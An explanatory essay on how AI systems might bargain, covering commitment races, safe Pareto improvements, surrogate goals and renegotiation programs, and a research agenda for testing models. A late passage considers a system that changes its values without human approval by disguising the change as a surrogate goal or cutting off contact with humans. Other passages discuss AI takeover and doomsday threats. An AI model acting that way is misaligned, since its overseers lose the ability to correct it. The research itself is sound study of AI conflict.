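3. The system that published later may make its decision depend on what the earlier one decides. The earlier one may not do the same.

Suppose A commits at one second past noon to standing firm, and B makes the same commitment a second later, before seeing A's. They would crash without the trial period, but during it B can submit the decision "withdraw if A keeps its commitment". A then gets 3 and B gets 1. If each is equally likely to be first, each averages 2, the same as if neither could commit early. The trial period also gives them time to notice less obvious conflicts between their commitments and to look for a better deal.

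However, the protocol still rewards whoever publishes first, so systems would compete for a faster connection to the register, much as they may compete to deploy the first smart contract. B might also keep its commitment in the hope that A will withdraw. The protocol works only if systems can't easily bind themselves elsewhere, since a system that secretly locks in its demand through a delegate avoids the trial period. To prevent this, the other users would have to refuse to deal with any system that did it, and each might prefer to keep dealing with it while the others refuse.

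The protocol is therefore most promising where a marketplace or another shared institution already controls how systems make commitments. Two powerful systems without one would first have to agree to use the register, preferably before either knew which would be faster.

### What to settle before committing

Before committing, a system should find out whether the other side is still free to respond. In Chicken, a system that commits gets 3 if the other side is free and sees the commitment in time, but may otherwise get 0. If waiting would lead to a deal worth 2, committing is worthwhile only if the system is more than two-thirds sure that the other side will see the commitment and be able to yield. If the other side would commit in the meantime, waiting is worth only 1, so the system needs to be only more than one-third sure.

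A system should also consider which other demands a reasonable opponent might think fair. In the computing-time example, if A reduced its demand from about 67 hours to 58 and B reduced its demand from 50 to 42, the demands would be compatible even though the two still disagreed about fairness. A system that lowers its demand this way gets less than it could have when the other side turns out to be more generous than expected, unless the agreement also covers how to divide whatever is left over.

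A commitment should state when it expires, who can release the system from it, and what happens if it clashes with another commitment. A release that needs both sides' consent is harder to exploit than one that applies automatically, but both sides must still be able to consent after the clash. If each has handed control to a program that can't negotiate, both may want to stop but have no way to do so. A system that isn't sure what it will want later can commit for a short period and renew if the commitment still makes sense.

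If a system commits to a demand but the other side can't verify this before making its own commitment, the system risks a clash without influencing the other side's choice. The system should therefore measure how long verification takes and publish its intended demand at least that long before locking it in. The other side could respond by quickly locking in a higher demand, so both should agree to publish drafts and to commit only after each has checked the other's.

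## Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Two systems that take all these precautions may still make incompatible demands. Suppose an agreement is worth 50 to each on average, a conflict is worth −50 to each, and their demands clash a quarter of the time. Each system's expected payoff is then 25. If they agree beforehand that a clash will lead to a milder outcome worth 0, and otherwise bargain as before, each system's expected payoff rises to 37.5.

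The gain depends on the two systems behaving exactly as before, because milder clashes can encourage bolder demands, as they did in the timing game. If the systems start clashing half the time, each is back to expecting 25. One side may fall below 25 even if clashes are less frequent than that. If A pushes for more, so that agreements give it 60 and B 40, and clashes rise to 40%, A expects 36 but B only 24.

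Safe Pareto improvements aim to limit the damage from conflict without encouraging bolder demands. As the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the idea, the parties make conflict less harmful but commit to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before. They don't need to agree on what is fair. Two systems can keep disagreeing about which rule to use for dividing computing time, as long as both prefer the less harmful conflict.

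### Playing a milder version of the same game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gave the first formal account. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a delegate whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each delegate chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both delegates raise armies, which leaves them in a game of Chicken over whether to demand the desert.

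The parliaments can't predict how their delegates will play the game, but they can instruct the delegates not to raise an army and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the delegates must value it | Without armies, real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
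| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing that probability, the parliaments can see that the change can't leave either country worse off.

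To state this generally, let Γ be the original game, Γ* the game that the delegates play instead, and Π(Γ) the outcome they would reach in Γ. Γ* is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every party i,

uᵢ(Π(Γ*)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where uᵢ measures the party's payoff by its own goals and not by those it gave its delegate.

The proof needs two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each side's payoffs. Real negotiators may violate both assumptions. A delegate that can make its own commitments might use an apparently inferior option, and names matter when people look for an obvious place to meet.

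Neither country would disarm alone, so each gives an instruction to play the milder game if the other country's instruction matches, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement has a program equilibrium that produces it, provided the original game gives each party at least its minimax payoff.

Sometimes one party can make the change alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource and each picks one of two projects. Robot 1 is always tempted to steal the resource, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both down. Robot 1's owner can bind it not to steal and tell it to value the projects as before. Robot 2 then stops guarding, the robots choose the same projects they would have chosen anyway, and both owners do better whichever projects those are.

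### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. In the earlier threat example, A demanded 3 units of computing time from B and threatened an attack that would reduce A's payoff by 1 and B's by 10. Suppose B hands its decisions to a successor that also cares about a useless archive of random numbers and would mind losing it slightly more than being attacked. Deleting the archive would reduce A's payoff by only 0.5, so A threatens that instead.

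If B's side pays four times out of five in either case, the averages are as follows:

| | A gains | B really loses |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens the machines | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| A threatens the archive | 2.3 | 2.4 |

B still gives in as often as before. The surrogate goal makes the threats that A carries out harmless, but it doesn't deter A from making threats.

A has to believe that the successor would pay to save the archive. If A thinks the chance of payment would fall from 80% to below about 77%, A does better to threaten the machines instead. B has a reason to cheat, because B itself would lose nothing if A deleted the archive. So, as with any delegate, A has to verify that the successor has the new goal and that B can't overrule the successor.

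B may not need to change its successor's goals so broadly. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, B only needs to be as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against what it values. If A doubts this, B can choose a surrogate that takes fewer resources to attack, which makes up for the risk that B will ignore A's threat.

### Renegotiating after a clash

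A renegotiation program makes its owner's original demand and changes the result only if that demand leads to a bad outcome for everyone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give its structure, which in plain words is:

```
read the opponent's program
if it is not a renegotiation program:
    play this program's default strategy against it
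otherwise:
    work out what the two default strategies would do
    if both programs would replace that outcome
        with the same better one:
        play this program's part of the better outcome
    otherwise:
        play this program's part of the default outcome
```

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. The assistants may insist on different slots because each believes the other will probably give way, in which case there is no meeting and both owners get 0. If both assistants name slot 3 as the fallback if they fail to agree, each owner gets 1 instead.

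The replacement outcome may still be terrible. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two systems negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs might have both systems attempt a takeover without doomsday devices instead. A gentler option is to simulate the war and honour the result. The Center lists single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as one historical precedent.

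DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly an agent can do. The limit is the lowest payoff the agent gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent expects to do at least as well as it would otherwise if it is willing to renegotiate up to the point where every agent gets its own lowest such payoff. If all agents do so, none ends up with less.

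In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so the limit is 1 for each owner. If two systems are dividing 100 units and one that concedes everything gets 0, the limit is 0, the same as the softened conflict at the start of this section. An agent can offer this fallback fairly safely because an opponent that forces a clash gets no more than it would have got by conceding everything. But the agents can't count on more than the limit, because there are always some beliefs under which they do no better, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

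### Token games that the parties play themselves

Delegates with altered goals are hard to verify, and two governments or two AI systems may not want delegates at all. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, propose a method that requires only that others can see afterwards if a promise was broken. The parties first commit to a real plan for each possible result of a token game, which means nothing in itself. They then write down their moves in the game and reveal them simultaneously.

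In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or sending its navy. Either could claim the whole seaway, but by default neither does, because a country that did so alone would face international outrage.

| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first chooses the navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
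| Only the second chooses the navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose the navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the countries should play both games the same way. If only the first country writes "navy", a public lottery gives it the whole seaway with probability 2/3 and otherwise gives the seaway to the second country. Getting the whole seaway is worth 8 and losing it is worth −1, so the expected payoffs are 5 for the first country and 2 for the second. If both write "navy", they go to war half the time and share control otherwise. The paper prints −5.5 for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula. Some risk of war has to remain, or the countries would have less reason to avoid writing "navy".

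This method can't help in plain Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, the outcomes worth 3 and 1 are already efficient, so raising either player's payoff would lower the other's. The token game must leave both 3 and 1 unchanged. The only formula of the form mx + b, where x is the original payoff, that does this has m = 1 and b = 0, so a crash still gives 0. Delegates avoid this problem because their owners can tell them to value a crash at 0 when it is worth more.

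Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around it with money. In one scheme, the players sell an outsider the right to a payment that depends on the token game. Applied to the same game of Chicken, it could work like this:

1. If both players write "stand firm", they both yield instead, get 2 each, and each pay the outsider 2. Both end up with 0, just as in a crash.
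2. After any other result, they do what they wrote and pay nothing.
3. In the mixed equilibrium, both write "stand firm" a quarter of the time, so the right to the payment is worth 1 on average.
4. If the outsider buys it for 1 and the players share the price, each player's average rises from 1.5 to 2.

Each player still has as much to lose from a clash, so neither has a reason to demand more, but nothing is destroyed. The scheme requires that the players have made no other commitments before the sale, that the outsider has no influence on the game, and that the price stays hidden until the game is over. The model also assumes that players can pay any amount. A system can't pay a sum as bad for it as its own destruction, so the scheme suits commercial disputes better than wars of survival.

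Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods on 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made token games succeed much more often and brought larger gains. These frequencies may not carry over to real conflicts, whose payoffs aren't random.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who sets the rules, such as someone designing a market for AI agents. It shows that a designer can sometimes establish that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how the players would act under either.

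### Why an agent might refuse to take part

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be with their original strategies. An agent may still decline to take part, for example because it fears that its willingness to soften conflict will encourage others to press harder.

DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In their model, an agent is certain that an opponent that doesn't renegotiate will respond to the agent's renegotiation program just as it would to the default strategy inside that program. This is plausible if opponents read programs closely, because the program and its default strategy behave identically towards an opponent that refuses to renegotiate. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an opponent might rely on a cruder signal, such as whether an agent uses these agreements at all, and demand more from any agent that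 does.

The Center also reports a flaw in the more elaborate program used to prove the limit. That program offers its fallback even to an opponent that renegotiates more aggressively, so the opponent risks little by doing so. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the Center has not formally confirmed it.

Another doubt is that the proof assumes agents choose their programs independently, whereas a system that broadcasts its commitment first may influence the others' choices. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, though it wants to check this more precisely.

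### What stops demands from rising

The limit on losses proved by DiGiovanni and colleagues could do harm if the systems were free to change their demands. In the timing game, if each system got 1 (the lowest efficient payoff) from a clash instead of 0, both would commit every time. Each would then get 1, down from an average of 1.5.

Agents therefore have reason to take part only with others whose demands don't depend on the softer conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two versions of this condition, both of which it treats as provisional:

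- **Participation independence.** An agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** An agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

A demand can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose A's developers expect most rivals to join, so they give A a fixed demand of 60%. A makes this demand whether or not B joins, which satisfies participation independence. But if the developers had known that B would refuse, they would have chosen 50%, so the demand fails foreknowledge independence.

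Using the numbers from the start of the section, suppose that both sides have raised their demands in this way and now clash 60% of the time. B expects 20 if the agreement is in force and −10 if B refuses to join, so it joins. Yet B would have expected 25 if neither side had known about such agreements. Participation independence makes joining better than refusing, but it doesn't guarantee that the parties gain from the agreement's existence.

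Foreknowledge independence would prevent this, but it is much harder to check. B can run A's program to see whether A's demand changes when B refuses, but inspecting the program won't show what A's developers would have chosen years earlier if they had expected something else. The Center considers it an open question whether agents need the stricter condition.

It may help for A to adopt a surrogate goal before setting its demands, and to let the resulting system set them. Threats against the surrogate would hurt that system, so it would want to avoid provoking them. If A sets its demands first, it can choose bold ones, knowing that later threats against the surrogate won't harm its current goals.

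### Which improvement, and compared with what?

The parties may also disagree about which milder outcome to use, and this brings back the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's variant of the desert dispute, one possible agreement would let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever the demands clash. Aliceland prefers this agreement, but Bobbesia prefers the original one.

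They advise being accommodating. A party that accepts whichever safe improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is available, will usually still gain. If both sides are equally accommodating, they need some way to choose, and a symmetric agreement may be the obvious choice. Renegotiation programs can instead offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which makes a match more likely. In the random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tended to increase the conflict over which improvement to adopt, because payments let the players shift gains between them.

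Caspar Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection to the theory he helped to create. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, a safe Pareto improvement may be better than one particular default but not better than everything else an agent could do. In the desert dispute, the default is to let the delegates play the original game. Aliceland could instead order its delegate to raise an army and demand the desert no matter what. If Bobbesia gave way, Aliceland would get 2, which the milder game doesn't guarantee. The proof that the milder game can be an equilibrium doesn't answer this objection, because many other arrangements can be equilibria too.

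One reply is to look for changes that help the agents whatever strategies they start from, as renegotiation programs do. Such a program could use Aliceland's unconditional demand as its default strategy. A second reply is to separate the decisions, so that an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it considers other commitments. The first reply seems stronger to the extent that its assumptions about beliefs hold. For the second to work, an agent would still need a reason to take the decisions in that order.

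Safety also rules out some attractive deals. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game that might end with either player getting 4 and the other 0. If those two results are equally likely, each player averages 2, so a deal that gives each of them 3 would be better on average. But the deal isn't safe, because the player who would have got 4 would end up with less, and a player who is confident of winning will refuse it.

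### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. Its 2026 agenda is about how developers or early AI systems could rule out these improvements by mistake.

An early system might make a crude commitment, such as an unconditional demand that its successors can't soften. Or it might remove the other side's reason to agree, for example by fixing its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal. In a commitment race, a system could do either before considering the alternatives.

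Sensible safety rules might also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid a system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give it. The system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. That is debatable, because a system that wanted to change its values for other reasons could describe the change as a surrogate goal or cut off its own contact with humans. Developers could avoid some of this risk by approving a specific surrogate goal in advance.

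The Center plans to test whether current models make such mistakes. The tests would look for models that:

- recommend commitments that rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for one;
- fail to suggest an improvement where it would clearly help;
- misunderstand the definition after reading an explanation, or reason badly about what other parties would do;
- express too much confidence about questions on which experts disagree;
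- make a high-stakes commitment without looking for alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The Center would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that instruct other agents. It also wants to find out whether simply giving a model material on the subject improves its behaviour. It warns that clear failures may appear in only a small share of cases and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. Training models to avoid these mistakes could also backfire if it made them delay helpful commitments.

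So far, the agenda's only evidence on current models is anecdotal. The Center's researchers found them mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though useful for some tasks. They give no scores and don't compare models. They were also using the models as research assistants, and a model that can't repair a proof might still accept a milder fallback in a negotiation. Developers who want to rely on such agreements should give agents incompatible demands and test whether they make the conflict less harmful without demanding more.
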